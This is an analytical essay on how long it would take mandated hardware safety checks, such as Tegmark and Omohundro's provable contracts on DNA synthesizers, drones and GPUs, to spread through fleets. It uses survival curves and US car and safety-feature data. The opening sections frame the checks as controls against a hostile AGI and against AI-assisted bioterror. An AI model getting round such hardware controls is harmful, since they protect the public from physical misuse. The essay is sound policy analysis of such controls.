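# How equipment lifetimes limit the spread of mandatory hardware safety checks

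## What would a hardware safety mandate require, and why do existing machines matter?

A hardware safety check is a component built into a machine that blocks an action unless the action meets a stated rule. Simple checks are common. A microwave oven, for example, will not heat with its door open. Since 2023, several AI safety researchers have argued for far more demanding checks in machines that an AI system, or a person helped by one, could use to do physical harm, such as DNA synthesizers, drones and robots. They reason that computation harms nobody until it leads to an action in the world, which requires an actuator, a device that turns a signal into a physical action, such as a motor, a valve or a brake. The term also covers the machine built around the device, such as a drone or a DNA synthesizer.

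A government could require such checks. The simplest rule would cover only newly made machines, so older ones would keep working without the check until they wore out. How fast the check spreads would then depend heavily on how long people keep their cars, drones, factory controllers and laboratory instruments running.

### How the check would work

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes the strict form of the mandate, in which machines require mathematical proofs of safety. Tegmark and Omohundro are worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches and then overtakes the best people in every area. Testing can find faults in a system but cannot show that none remain, and they expect a hostile AGI to find whatever the testers missed. A proof would withstand that kind of attack, because no AGI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem.

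For a DNA synthesizer, a machine that builds strands of DNA to order, people first write down the rule that every order must satisfy, using a formal language that a computer can process. A customer (or an AI) then sends the synthesizer a sequence and a proof that making it complies with the rule. Secure hardware checks the proof, and synthesis starts only if the proof is valid. Omohundro, in *Regulating AGI*, states this condition as "if and only if", so there is no override for a sender who seems trustworthy. The machine doesn't need much computing power, since checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Tegmark (2023), in *Provably Safe AI*, mentions a proof checker written in 350 lines of Python.

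Tegmark and Omohundro call the gatekeeping part of this arrangement a provable contract, meaning secure hardware that controls an action by first checking that the action complies with a formal specification. The name generalises "smart contracts", the self-executing programs that run on blockchains. Provably compliant hardware is physical hardware whose operation is governed by a provable contract. Their examples are a lock that opens only for the correct key, a plane that will not fly into buildings, and a GPU (the type of chip on which most AI runs) that will not execute code lacking a proof of its own compliance. A contract can also require something weaker than a full proof, such as a valid cryptographic signature. Because rules need changing, the scheme includes meta-contracts, which set how people may rewrite a contract, for instance by a vote.

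These safeguards have to withstand someone with tools and physical access to the machine. Tegmark and Omohundro want sensors that detect tampering and then erase the cryptographic keys, without which the device is useless to the intruder. That favours checks designed into the machine from the start over hardware added later.

The devices they name are DNA synthesizers, chemical synthesis equipment, drones, robots, GPUs and the plants that manufacture GPUs. Their first priority is nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories. Next are the GPUs that run AGI, the factories that make those chips and the supply chains for those factories, partly because controlling that sector could slow the most advanced AI. They don't rank ordinary vehicles and factory machinery separately, but they want compliant hardware in critical infrastructure generally, and Omohundro later gave the example of a self-driving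 car that becomes a weapon when someone hacks its control systems.

A year later, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors included Tegmark and Omohundro, placed the proposal in a wider family of approaches. Each has a world model (a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings), a safety specification (a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable) and a verifier, which supplies a certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the model. The certificate can be an outright proof or an upper bound on the probability of harm.

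### Whether it would work

Critics think the rule and the world model are the hard part, and that AI will not make them easy soon. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argued that AI models are far too large for anyone to prove useful things about them directly, and that adding a world model only moves the problem, because someone must then show that the model matches reality. He thought that proving a DNA sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand more years of microbiology. Andrew Dickson pointed to the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers verified that its software was free of certain internal faults, which guaranteed nothing about the landing. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the framework, quotes Dickson at length and replies that a model can be inexact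 and still sound. A model that says only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be right without predicting the temperature, and a monitor can switch the system to a cautious backup when observations stray from the model. This seems to me too modest a defence for the strongest claims of 2023, but a good one for narrower checks. For example, a synthesizer can check that an order carries a biosafety board's signature without any theory of the human body.

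Suppose that the check works, that nobody can remove it, and that manufacturers know how to build it. These are large assumptions, but they isolate the question of how long the check would take to spread. The same question would arise for a much cruder check.

### Machines already in use

Tegmark and Omohundro describe a finished state in which provable contracts protect every sensitive device. They model the route there on drug regulation. Just as a company must satisfy the regulator before it sells a drug, the law would require providers of sufficiently powerful hardware to ensure that it runs no code without a proof of compliance. Tegmark and Omohundro consider the expense, asking whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion in a world economy of $105 trillion, and they answer the worry that automated program verification might take decades. But they offer no timetable and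 no plan for hardware that providers have already sold, and they don't discuss how many years it would take to replace the world's machines.

In *Provably Safe AI*, Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024) expect AI to replace insecure software rapidly, but they write that replacing insecure hardware "will be a much larger project". In their hopeful scenario, an AI model writes verified substitutes for the world's faulty programs, and chipmakers use the same model to design secure chips. An old computer can receive the new software through an update, but the chip already soldered into it stays the same however quickly better designs arrive. Goldhaber and Omohundro also expect society to demand protection mainly after an attack has done damage, which would start the replacement late.

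How much the leftover machines matter depends on the danger. If the check prevents accidents, a fleet in which half the machines have it gets very roughly half the benefit. Deliberate misuse is different. Tegmark and Omohundro borrow a scenario in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make the DNA, and spread the result with drones. They point out that checks could stop the plot at every stage. But a group that can choose its equipment will look for a synthesizer and a drone from before the rule. One blocked stage is enough to defeat the plot, so the world does not need the check in every machine of every kind. It does need at least one stage at which no unchecked machine is within the plotters' reach, and 90 percent coverage may not achieve that. (Coverage is the share of machines in use that carry the check.)

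A legislature can require a hardware safety check in two basic ways. A new-production mandate applies only to machines made or sold after a set date. A retrofit order requires owners to add the check to machines they already have, which is faster in theory but puts the cost and trouble on them. Both usually allow a lead time, which for new production is the period between the rule's adoption and the first date on which all new machines must comply.

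Under a new-production mandate, how quickly the check spreads depends on how long machines last, and several different figures are used to measure that. Suppose a family buys a new car in 2020, then sells it in 2026 and buys another new one. The next owner drives the old car until 2037 and then scraps it. The family's replacement cycle, the time one owner keeps a machine before buying another, is six years. The car's service lifetime, from first use to final withdrawal across all its owners, is seventeen years. If a rule had required the check in all new cars from 2025, the family would have had it by 2026 and the changeover would have seemed quick to them, but their old car would have stayed on the road without it for another eleven years.

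The installed base, or fleet, is all the cars in use at a given time. The average age of those cars is the figure people most easily mistake for a lifetime. If every car lasted exactly seventeen years and sales never changed, the fleet would hold equal numbers of cars of every age from new to seventeen, and their average age would be eight and a half. Anyone who took that for the lifetime would expect old cars to disappear in half the time they really take. Because real cars last for different lengths of time, analysts use a survival curve, which gives the share of one production year's machines still in use at each age. From that curve and sales records, they can work out fleet turnover, the replacement of old machines by new ones through ordinary retirement and purchase, and so the date when coverage reaches a chosen level.

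### How much time there might be

Whether a slow changeover is a problem depends on when AI systems become capable enough to need the check, and informed people disagree about that by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a poll from April and May 2026. It defines AGI strictly, as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The median for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting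 events, was 2047. Multiplying by the 80 percent gives the experts an overall chance of roughly one in five by 2039 and two in five by 2050.

Staff at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, expect things much sooner. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91 percent of them think AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) gives the sample sizes as 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults. The discovery question is not comparable with the panel's, since a system could make a Nobel-level discovery in chemistry and still do accounting poorly. A question about people's own jobs is closer to the panel's definition. Over half of the staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, compared with only 5 percent of US workers.

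Anthropic's employees have a stake in the matter, and their jobs may suit AI unusually well, but the recent record favours the faster forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the past 18 months and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, that experts had also been too slow, and that leaders of AI companies had been only a little too optimistic. For example, the experts in the panel's own poll guessed that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, succeeding four times out of five. Before the poll closed, a test of Anthropic's Mythos model put the figure at 3 hours and 6 minutes, as the Forecasting Research Institute noted. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, went further than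 most of Anthropic's staff were asked to go, and forecast that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research team will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress.

If cars lasted seventeen years, sales held steady, and every new car carried the check from January 2027 with no lead time, the last unchecked car would leave the road at the start of 2044, six years before the panel's median date. At the end of 2030, more than three quarters of the cars in use would still lack the check.

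## How does a machine's lifetime set the date of full coverage?

The 2044 date for the last unchecked car depends on every car lasting exactly seventeen years, but some are wrecked within months and others are still running at thirty. If the mean stays at seventeen years but lifetimes vary by a fairly ordinary amount, about a fifth of the cars in use at the start of 2044 would still lack the check, and coverage would not reach 95 percent until 2053. The mean lifetime is enough for a fair estimate of when half the fleet will have the check, but estimating when the changeover will end also requires knowing how much lifetimes vary.

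### The coverage formula

Suppose people buy N new machines every year, and from some date every new machine carries the check. Let S(a) be the value of the survival curve at age a, which starts at 1 and falls towards 0.

Of the machines sold a years ago, N × S(a) are still in use. Adding these up over all ages gives the whole fleet, which is N times the area under the survival curve. That area equals the mean lifetime, L, because each machine counts towards the curve for as many years as it lasts. So the fleet contains N × L machines.

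The machines with the check, t years after the date, are those aged t or less. There are N times as many of them as the area under the curve from age 0 to age t. Dividing by the fleet removes N and leaves the coverage:

C(t) = (1/L) ∫₀ᵗ S(a) da

Few machines retire young, so coverage usually climbs at first by about 1/L a year, or 5.5 percentage points if L is 18 years. It slows later because more of the machines being retired already have the check, and replacing those doesn't raise coverage.

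How much the growth in coverage slows depends on how machine lifetimes are distributed. If every machine lasts exactly L years, growth doesn't slow at all. Coverage after t years is t/L, so it reaches 50 percent after 0.50L years and 95 percent after 0.95L years.

At the other extreme, every machine has the same chance of retirement each year, regardless of its age. The survival curve is then e^(−a/L) and coverage is 1 − e^(−t/L). Half the fleet has the check after 0.69L, but reaching 95 percent takes 3.0L.

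Most equipment wears out gradually, so it falls between these two cases. The usual model for it is the Weibull distribution, whose survival curve is exp(−(a/λ)^k). The scale λ is the age at which 37 percent of the machines are still in use, and the shape k controls how quickly the risk of retirement grows with age. The risk is constant when k = 1 and proportional to age when k = 2, so with k = 2 a machine aged twenty faces twice the risk of one aged ten. For k = 2, the mean lifetime L is 0.886λ and coverage is C(t) = erf(t/λ), where erf is the error function, which any spreadsheet can evaluate. Coverage reaches 50 percent after 0.54L and 95 percent after 1.56L.

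With a mean lifetime of 18 years, the waits in years come out as follows.

| Survival curve | 50% coverage | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every machine lasts exactly 18 years | 9.0 | 16.2 | 17.1 | 17.8 |
| Weibull, shape 2 | 9.7 | 23.6 | 28.1 | 37.0 |
| Constant yearly chance of retirement | 12.5 | 41.4 | 53.9 | 82.9 |

The dates for half coverage are within four years of each other, but the dates for 99 percent coverage are 65 years apart. Knowing only that a machine lasts 18 years on average is enough to predict the first half of the changeover fairly well, but it helps very little in predicting the last few percent, which depend on the longest-lived machines.

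Suppose that half of the machines sold each year go to busy users and last exactly 9 years, while the other half go to careful owners and last exactly 27. The mean lifetime is 18 years, but coverage takes 25 years to reach 95 percent, compared with 17 years for a fleet of identical 18-year machines. It takes longer because after year 9 the only unchecked machines left belong to the careful owners, who keep them for up to 18 more years.

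### Which curve fits real machines?

Published lifetimes need to be checked before they go into the formula. *Lifespan of Commodities, Part II* (Oguchi, Murakami and colleagues, 2010), a literature review, found that studies differ in how they define a product's lifespan and how they estimate it. *Significance of Lifetime Distribution for Estimating Average Lifetime of Products* (Daigo and Oguchi, 2018) reports that the estimated average can also change with the type of lifetime distribution used.

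The coverage formula needs lifetimes measured by following the machines sold in one year until they are all gone. Recording the ages of machines discarded in one year can give a different result. *Lifespan distribution type*, by Japan's National Institute for Environmental Studies, which keeps a database of product lifespans, explains that the ages of discarded goods depend on how many goods firms shipped in the past. If sales have boomed recently, most existing machines are young, so most of the machines that break are young too, and the average age at disposal is far below the true lifetime.

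*Accelerating vehicle fleet turnover to achieve sustainable mobility goals* (Naumov, Keith and Sterman, 2022) uses retirement records for real vehicles instead of a Weibull curve or any other formula. Its model divides American cars and light trucks into one-year age groups and retires each group at the rate recorded for vehicles of that age. The model extends one from *Vehicle fleet turnover and the future of fuel economy* (Keith, Houston and Naumov, 2019). The 2022 paper gives the mean useful life as about 17 years, with many vehicles lasting 30 years or more.

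A thought experiment with the 2019 model can test the simple curves. Physics World's *Long vehicle-lifetimes would exacerbate rollback of CAFE fuel-efficiency standards* (2019) reports that if every car sold from tomorrow were electric, 10 percent of the cars on the road twenty years later would still burn fuel. If every new car were instead fitted with the check, coverage would likewise be 90 percent after twenty years. With a mean lifetime of 17 years, a Weibull curve of shape 2 leaves 14 percent of cars unchecked at that point, while shape 2.5 leaves 10 percent, which matches the model. Identical lifetimes would leave none, and a constant chance of retirement would leave 31 percent, so both extremes fit cars poorly.

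Researchers who study Japanese products have used a shape parameter of about 3.6 for passenger cars and 2.4 for refrigerators, washing machines and similar appliances. The car figure would not suit America, because with a mean lifetime of 17 years it leaves only one car in two hundred running at thirty, which is hard to reconcile with "many". A shape of 2 leaves one in eleven, so it looks like a reasonable default for durable machines, though perhaps slightly pessimistic for American cars. Raising the shape from 2 to 2.5 brings the 95 percent date for an 18-year machine forward from 28 years to 25.

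*An Empirical and Customisable Fleet Renewal Model for Prospective Scenarios*, by Viry, Planès and colleagues, sets out to improve a simulator that described each new generation of airliners with a ready-made S-shaped curve, under which 98 percent of the fleet changes over in 26 years. The paper uses records of individual aircraft to measure how strongly airlines favour the oldest planes when they retire some. The preference is mild, since a plane built a year earlier is only about 11 percent more likely to be retired. The new model still produces an S-shaped changeover, but the last planes of the old generation take longer to leave than they did in the simulator, because airlines retire some newer planes while older ones keep flying.

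If owners lose a kind of machine mainly through accidents, as they may with small drones, the constant-chance curve could fit better than one based on how cars age. The constant-chance curve has a long tail, but a short mean lifetime largely makes up for it. If the mean lifetime is four years, for example, three times that is only twelve years.

### Why the average age misleads

People who want a lifetime often find an average age first, since market researchers publish it every year. In a steady fleet the two are related by

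average age = (L/2)(1 + CV²)

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of lifetimes divided by their mean. With identical lifetimes CV is zero and the average age is L/2. Any variation pushes it up, because long-lived machines pile up in the fleet. In the fleet where half the machines last 9 years and half last 27, the 27-year machines make up only half of sales but three quarters of the machines in use, and the average age is 11¼ years instead of 9. For a mean lifetime of 18 years, the Weibull curve of shape 2 gives an average age of 11.5 years. A constant chance of retirement gives 18, the only one of these cases in which average age and mean lifetime agree.

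The average age of American vehicles reached 13 years for the first time in 2026, according to Herald Economy's *새차 너무 비싸”…차 한번 사면 13년씩 타는 미국인들* (2026). The Korean headline, about Americans who drive a car for 13 years after buying it, confuses the average age with the replacement cycle.

When a fleet isn't steady, ranking machines by average age can even put their lifespans in the wrong order. S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025) gives an average age of 14.5 years for passenger cars and 11.9 for light trucks, the category that includes pickups and SUVs. Yet Naumov and colleagues single out light trucks as especially likely to last more than thirty years. The average truck is younger because buyers have been moving from cars to trucks, so a larger share of trucks are new. Battery electric vehicles average only 3.7 years in the same data because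 most of them are new.

### Estimating a lifetime from stock and sales

For many machines, nobody has published a survival curve or even an average age. NIES's *Estimation method* describes four ways to estimate a lifetime. Researchers can record the ages of discarded goods, though they will miss whatever owners have exported or dumped illegally. They can compare the number of machines still in use at each age with the number originally shipped. They can count the machines of each age at the start and end of a period and see how many have gone. Or they can use the total in use and past sales to find the lifetime that makes the two agree, which requires no age data.

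The last method can be shortened to dividing the fleet by yearly sales, which gives L because a steady fleet contains N × L machines. S&P Global Mobility counted 289 million light vehicles in use in the United States and just over 16 million new registrations in a year, which gives 18 years. Constant sales are a fair assumption for this market at present, since Mobility Global's *U.S. Vehicle Sales Unlikely to Regain Pre-Pandemic Levels This Decade* (2026) forecasts 16.1 million sales for 2026.

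The same data can be used to estimate vehicle lifetime in a second way. S&P Global Mobility put the scrappage rate, its measure of vehicles leaving the active population, at 4.5 percent. If 4.5 percent of a fleet of constant size leaves each year, the mean lifetime is 1 divided by 0.045, or about 22 years.

The two answers differ because the fleet is growing. Scrappage of 4.5 percent removes 13 million vehicles while people register 16 million, so the fleet grows by 3 million, exactly the growth that S&P Global Mobility reports. If the fleet stayed the same size, sales would equal retirements and both calculations would give the same lifetime. In a growing fleet, some sales add vehicles instead of replacing old ones, so dividing the fleet by sales gives too short a lifetime. Dividing by retirements usually gives too long a lifetime, because most vehicles retired today were sold in earlier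 years, when the fleet was smaller.

If growth has been steady, the true figure should therefore lie between 18 and 22 years. With a Weibull curve of shape 2 and growth of 1 percent a year, a mean of about 20.6 years fits both numbers, and 95 percent coverage takes about 30 years. This implies an average age of about 12 years, a little below the measured 12.8. Weak sales after 2019 left fewer young vehicles in the fleet, which would explain some of the gap. The 17 years that Naumov and colleagues use comes from older retirement records. Anyone who has only totals should probably use the whole range from 17 to 22 years. In a fleet of constant size with the same curve, 95 percent coverage would then take 27 to 34 years from the date of compliance.

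A single unusual year can distort the ratio of stock to sales. When Japan switched off analogue television in 2011, households rushed to replace their sets, and sales rose to two and a half times their 2008 level. The ratio dropped by six or seven years, although actual lifetimes fell by only about three years according to a fuller model. A mandate could cause a similar spike if buyers rush to get the last machines without the check, and an analyst who used that year's sales would estimate much too short a lifetime.

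The NIES definitions also use the word "domestic" throughout, which matters because an exported machine can stay in use abroad. American figures treat an exported car as gone, though it may run for another ten years in another country. That hardly matters for a rule meant to reduce American road deaths, but it would matter a great deal for a rule on DNA synthesizers, since a virus made on an exported machine could spread back to the country that exported it.

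### Fast-growing fleets

When a fleet grows quickly, the share of machines with the check and the number without it can tell very different stories.

If machines have a mean lifetime of five years and a constant chance of retirement, a fleet of constant size would take 15 years to reach 95 percent coverage. If sales double every year, it takes about 3.4 years, because the fleet grows tenfold in that time and every machine added has the check.

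But about half of the original unchecked machines are still in use at that point. Sales growth reduces their share of all machines, but their number falls only as people retire them, at the same pace as if sales had never grown. It takes 15 years for 95 percent of them to go. If the danger comes from what each old machine can do, then at 95 percent coverage the danger from them is still about half what it was on the day the rule took effect.

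Growth this fast also makes shortcuts for estimating a lifetime unreliable. The true mean lifetime in this example is five years, but dividing the fleet by its current annual sales gives 1.1 years. The average age of the machines in use is also 1.1 years, as is the average age at which people discard them, a distortion that NIES warns about. Dividing the fleet by annual retirements does give five years, but only because the chance of retirement is constant in this example. The fleet of AI chips is clearly growing fast, so a low average age would be weak evidence of how long the chips last.

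A shrinking market delays coverage. If sales of an 18-year machine halved permanently on the day the rule took effect, and owners kept their old machines no longer than before, coverage on the shape-2 curve would reach 95 percent after 32 years instead of 28.

### Three measures of coverage

So far, coverage has meant the share of machines, counting each one equally. That figure is the easiest to measure, but it may not be the one that matters.

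For accidents, it makes more sense to count use than machines. A delivery van that runs all day has more chances to hurt someone than a pickup driven twice a month, and new vehicles generally do more of the driving. Naumov and colleagues' model therefore gives each age group its own yearly mileage. Suppose, purely for illustration, that use falls by 4 percent with each year of age. For an 18-year machine on the shape-2 curve, the check would cover 95 percent of all use after about 23 years, when only 89 percent of machines had it.

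For deliberate misuse, the relevant measure is the chance that someone looking for an unchecked machine finds one. Suppose 95 percent of machines have the check and a searcher tries 50 at random. The chance that all 50 have it is 0.95 to the 50th power, or about 8 percent, so the searcher has a 92 percent chance of finding at least one unchecked machine. At 99 percent coverage, that chance is still 39 percent. Keeping it to 5 percent requires 99.9 percent coverage, which 18-year machines on the shape-2 curve reach after 47 years.

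Even that overstates the rule's effect, because sellers of used equipment usually state the model and year, so nobody would search at random. Retirement may not put a machine out of reach either. Viry and colleagues complain that some planes listed as "stored" in their aircraft database have not flown in decades. A stored airliner needs a lot of work before it can fly again, but a stored synthesizer might need only new reagents.

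Some machines, however, are scarce, and their owners watch them closely. If only a few hundred of a kind exist, each in a guarded building, someone could visit the last 5 percent without the check. In a fleet of 289 million, by contrast, even the last 0.1 percent is 289,000 machines.

### When the result is a minimum

The formula gives the earliest possible date for a given level of coverage only if nobody retrofits the check to machines already in use, no manufacturer fits it before the rule requires it, and no owner scraps an old machine earlier than the survival curve implies. Owners might scrap machines early for a government payment or because a much better model has come out.

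Under those conditions, an unchecked machine can leave the fleet only through ordinary retirement, so the number remaining after t years cannot fall below the number given by the survival curve, regardless of future sales. But rapid growth in sales can shrink the share of machines without the check, as the doubling fleet showed. A claim that coverage cannot reach 95 percent before a certain date therefore needs a fourth condition, that sales will not grow faster than assumed in the calculation.

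The condition that no machines have the check before it becomes mandatory is probably the one that fails most often, because manufacturers frequently sell a feature for years before a government requires it, as they did with several car safety features. The formula still works if the count starts when the first machines carry the check and includes only the share of sales in those early years that had it.

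Viry and colleagues raise the deeper objection that the survival curve itself can move. If deliveries stop for five years, for example, airlines will keep their old planes flying longer. A "pull" model, like the formula here, takes retirement ages as given and calculates how many new aircraft airlines will need. A "push" model takes deliveries and the demand for flights as given and calculates how many old aircraft must retire. Viry and colleagues prefer the push model for aircraft because factories cannot change their output quickly, while an airline can easily keep an old plane for another year.

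The formula's dates are generally better treated as minimums than as exact predictions, because a shortage of new machines makes owners keep old ones longer, which delays coverage. Coverage would come earlier than predicted only if owners retired machines early in large numbers and factories could supply the replacements. Viry and colleagues point out that cutting the retirement age of aircraft from 25 years to 20 all at once would require an unrealistic surge in deliveries. In a steady fleet, airlines would have to replace a fifth of all aircraft immediately, which is five years' production.

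Climate researchers have reached similar conclusions about fuel-burning cars. A study led by Emil Dimanchev of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology found that limiting warming to 1.5°C would take both a fairly early ban on new fuel-burning cars, around 2030, and an average lifetime below ten years for the ones already sold. "People generally tend to underestimate how difficult it is to change a stock variable," Dimanchev told Axios for *One barrier to electric cars* (2022). In the coverage formula, using the shape-2 curve, the old cars still have 16 percent of their original share of the fleet twenty years after a ban if their mean lifetime is 18 years, and about 1 percent if it is ten.

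A delay in adopting the rule has lasting effects for the same reason. The calendar date for any level of coverage is the adoption date plus the lead time plus t. If a government adopted a rule in January 2027 with a three-year lead time, a fleet of 18-year machines on the shape-2 curve would reach 95 percent coverage in early 2058. Each further year of delay makes that date a year later and puts another N unchecked machines into use for an average of L years each. This adds N × L machine-years of unchecked operation, as much as the entire fleet would produce in one year. Keith and colleagues found this kind of lag when they modelled a proposal to freeze American fuel-economy standards from 2020 to 2026. The freeze would have raised the fleet's fuel consumption past 2040, long after the standards had begun to tighten again.

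## How long do cars stay on the road, and how fast did required safety features spread?

Cars are the best real fleet available for testing the coverage formula. Governments register almost every car, so analysts know how many from each model year remain as they age. For more than a decade, one American institute has also counted how many cars have particular safety features, including two that the law now requires on new cars.

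### The age of the fleet

American vehicles are getting older. The average age of the country's 284 million cars and light trucks was 12.5 years in 2023 (CollisionWeek, *Average Age of Light Vehicles in the US Hits Record High*, 2023) and 12.6 years in 2024 (Parekh, *Average age of vehicles in the US hits new record*, 2024). It reached 12.8 in 2025 and 13 in 2026, which Herald Economy attributes to expensive new cars and the cost of car loans. Mobility Global doubts that annual sales will return to their pre-pandemic level this decade, so the average will probably keep rising.

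The number of passenger cars fell below 100 million in 2025 for the first time since the 1970s, according to S&P Global Mobility. Light trucks now make up about two thirds of the fleet, so a rule written only for passenger cars would not cover most of it.

Experian's *Automotive Market Trends Report* (2026) has a slightly larger count, partly because it includes Puerto Rico. The fleet grew from 292.3 million to 296.5 million during 2025, as owners registered 16.2 million new vehicles and 12.0 million old ones went out of use. Those 12.0 million were 4.1 percent of the fleet at the start of the year, a little below the 4.5 percent S&P Global Mobility reported for 2024.

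Experian also breaks the fleet down by model year, which allows a direct test of the formula. At the end of 2025, model years 2006 to 2025 made up 83.4 percent of the fleet, and model years 2001 to 2025 made up 92.7 percent. If every vehicle from model year 2006 onward had carried a safety check, about 83 percent of the fleet would therefore have had one after twenty years. With a mean lifetime of 18 years and the shape-2 curve, the formula predicts 84 percent after twenty years and 92 percent after twenty-five.

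The longer lifetime of 20.6 years, which fitted the totals for a fleet growing by 1 percent a year, fits these shares less well, predicting 81 percent and 89 percent. Experian leaves the few 2026 and 2027 models out of its shares, and including them might add a point or two, which would make the longer lifetime fit even worse. American sales have been too uneven for either lifetime to fit perfectly. Still, 18 years looks like a good working figure for American vehicles, though perhaps 20 million of them date from 2000 or earlier.

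### Why China's young fleet is a mixed blessing

Cars in the European Union are a little over twelve years old on average, about the same as American cars. Chinese cars are much younger, which Carscoops' *The Average Chinese Car Is Under 7 Years Old* (2026) presents as helping the country's plans for electric cars by 2030.

Sales growth alone could explain the gap in average age. If Chinese cars lasted exactly as long as American ones and sales had grown steadily by 8 or 9 percent a year, the average Chinese car would be about seven years old. Actual sales have been less regular, so the calculation shows only that the gap could exist even if Chinese cars don't wear out sooner.

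Cars without a newly required check can take longer to disappear from a young fleet. If a government with such a fleet required a check on all new cars tomorrow, 38 percent of today's cars would still be running fifteen years later, compared with 30 percent in a fleet of constant size with the same lifetimes, because more of the young fleet's cars have most of their lives ahead of them. If sales keep growing, the share of newer cars can still rise quickly, and that share may be what planners care about for electric cars.

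These figures exclude heavy trucks and buses, and applying the 18-year car curve to trucks would be a guess. American regulators introduced stability control for large trucks and buses under a separate, later rule (Association for the Advancement of Automotive Medicine, *Electronic Stability System*, 2010, last updated May 2026). New trucks are also entering service more slowly at the moment, with sales down about 5 percent this year according to *Trucking By the Numbers 2026* (Wolfe, 2026).

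### How researchers count the cars with a feature

The best record of how safety features spread comes from the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an American nonprofit that collects insurance data. HLDI has published forecasts since 2012, and its *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) gives the fullest recent account of the method.

HLDI records whether a feature was standard, optional or unavailable for each model year of each model line. It then matches these records to the number of those vehicles still registered, using up to 40 model years at a time. A car may not have a feature that was offered as an option, so HLDI distinguishes "available" from "equipped". In 2023, automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a crash is imminent, was available on 36.3 percent of registered vehicles (standard on 20.6 percent and optional on 15.7 percent).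 HLDI estimates that 27.5 percent were equipped with it.

To make that estimate, HLDI used vehicle identification numbers from 13 manufacturers, which show the equipment each car had when it left the factory. It extended the results to other makes by comparing cars of similar age, size, class and price.

HLDI's forecast starts with recent new registrations, excluding the pandemic year 2020, and increases them by 0.7 percent a year, the average growth over three decades. To estimate retirements, HLDI calculates the share of vehicles that disappears between each year of age and the next, averaged over 30 years of records. It also assumes that attrition slows by 0.19 percent with each model year, as it has in the past.

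The remaining ingredient is the share of each model year that has the feature. HLDI fits this with a probit model, a standard method for quantities that run from 0 to 100 percent:

p = Φ(b₀ + b₁ × calendar year + b₂ × model year)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and the past data determine the three b values. The forecast is p times the expected number of vehicles from each model year, summed over all model years and divided by the total number of vehicles in the fleet.

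This is the same accounting as in the coverage formula, except that HLDI lets sales grow and the feature arrive gradually.

### What the counts show

The 2023 shares and the forecasts of when features will reach 95 percent come from HLDI's 2024 study. The 2029 figures come from its May 2025 update, as reported by the National Safety Council, an American safety charity. The stability control figures measure availability because HLDI had no data on how many buyers chose the option.

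| Feature | First model year | Obligation for new vehicles | Share in 2023 | Expected in 2029 | 95% expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability control | 1995 | Law, from September 2011 | 80% | – | 2034 |
| Rear cameras | 2002 | Law, from May 2018 | 57% | 78% | 2040 |
| Rear parking sensors | 1995 | None | 47% | 68% | 2043 |
| Automatic emergency braking | 2006 | Industry pledge, by September 2022 | 28% | 55% | 2045 |
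| Blind spot monitoring | 2007 | None | 30% | 56% | 2045 |
| Curve-adaptive headlights | 2004 | None | 7% | 16% | After 2050 |

Electronic stability control, which stops a skid by braking individual wheels, is the best test of the formula because it has been required the longest. It was available on 47 percent of vehicles in 2014, three years after the law took full effect. Starting from that share, the formula with an 18-year lifetime and the shape-2 curve predicts 79 percent for 2023, and HLDI counted 80 percent.

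Starting from the 2023 shares, the same calculation gives 95 percent coverage in 2033 for stability control, 2040 for rear cameras and 2046 for automatic emergency braking. HLDI predicts 2034, 2040 and 2045. The formula uses only two numbers, the mean lifetime and the shape, but its dates are within a year of those from HLDI's model, which is built on decades of registrations. Both forecasts could still be wrong, and the last few percent can't be checked until the 2030s at the earliest.

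Stability control will have taken 39 years from its first appearance to reach 95 percent, and rear cameras 38. Counted from the date of the law, the times are 23 and 22 years, both shorter than the 28 years the formula gives for a check that starts from nothing.

The difference comes from the cars that already had the feature. *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2011–2015* (2017), published by the U.S. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), puts the share of the fleet with stability control at 26 percent in 2011. Under the formula, a mandate starting from zero would take almost five years to reach that share, and subtracting five years from 28 leaves 23.

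Some of this early adoption was a response to the law. AAAM notes that the requirement was phased in from 2008, and by model year 2011 manufacturers were already fitting stability control to more than nine in ten new vehicles. A check that no manufacturer sells before its mandate would have no such head start, so 28 years from the date of compliance is a fairer estimate for it than the 22 or 23 in the car record.

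### How much difference a mandate makes

The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2015) compared forecasts for several features with and without a hypothetical mandate for all 2016 models. The mandate brought forward the date when a feature would reach 95 percent of registered vehicles by six years at most. Front crash prevention, which warns the driver of a likely collision or brakes the car, was forecast to reach that level in 2039 with the mandate and in 2045 without it.

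A federal mandate would have sped up the spread of front crash prevention by only six years, because a mandate affects only new cars and manufacturers were already adopting the feature. By model year 2014, it was standard or optional on 42 percent of model lines. The law would have shortened the period in which some new cars had the feature and others didn't, but it would not have taken old cars off the road any sooner.

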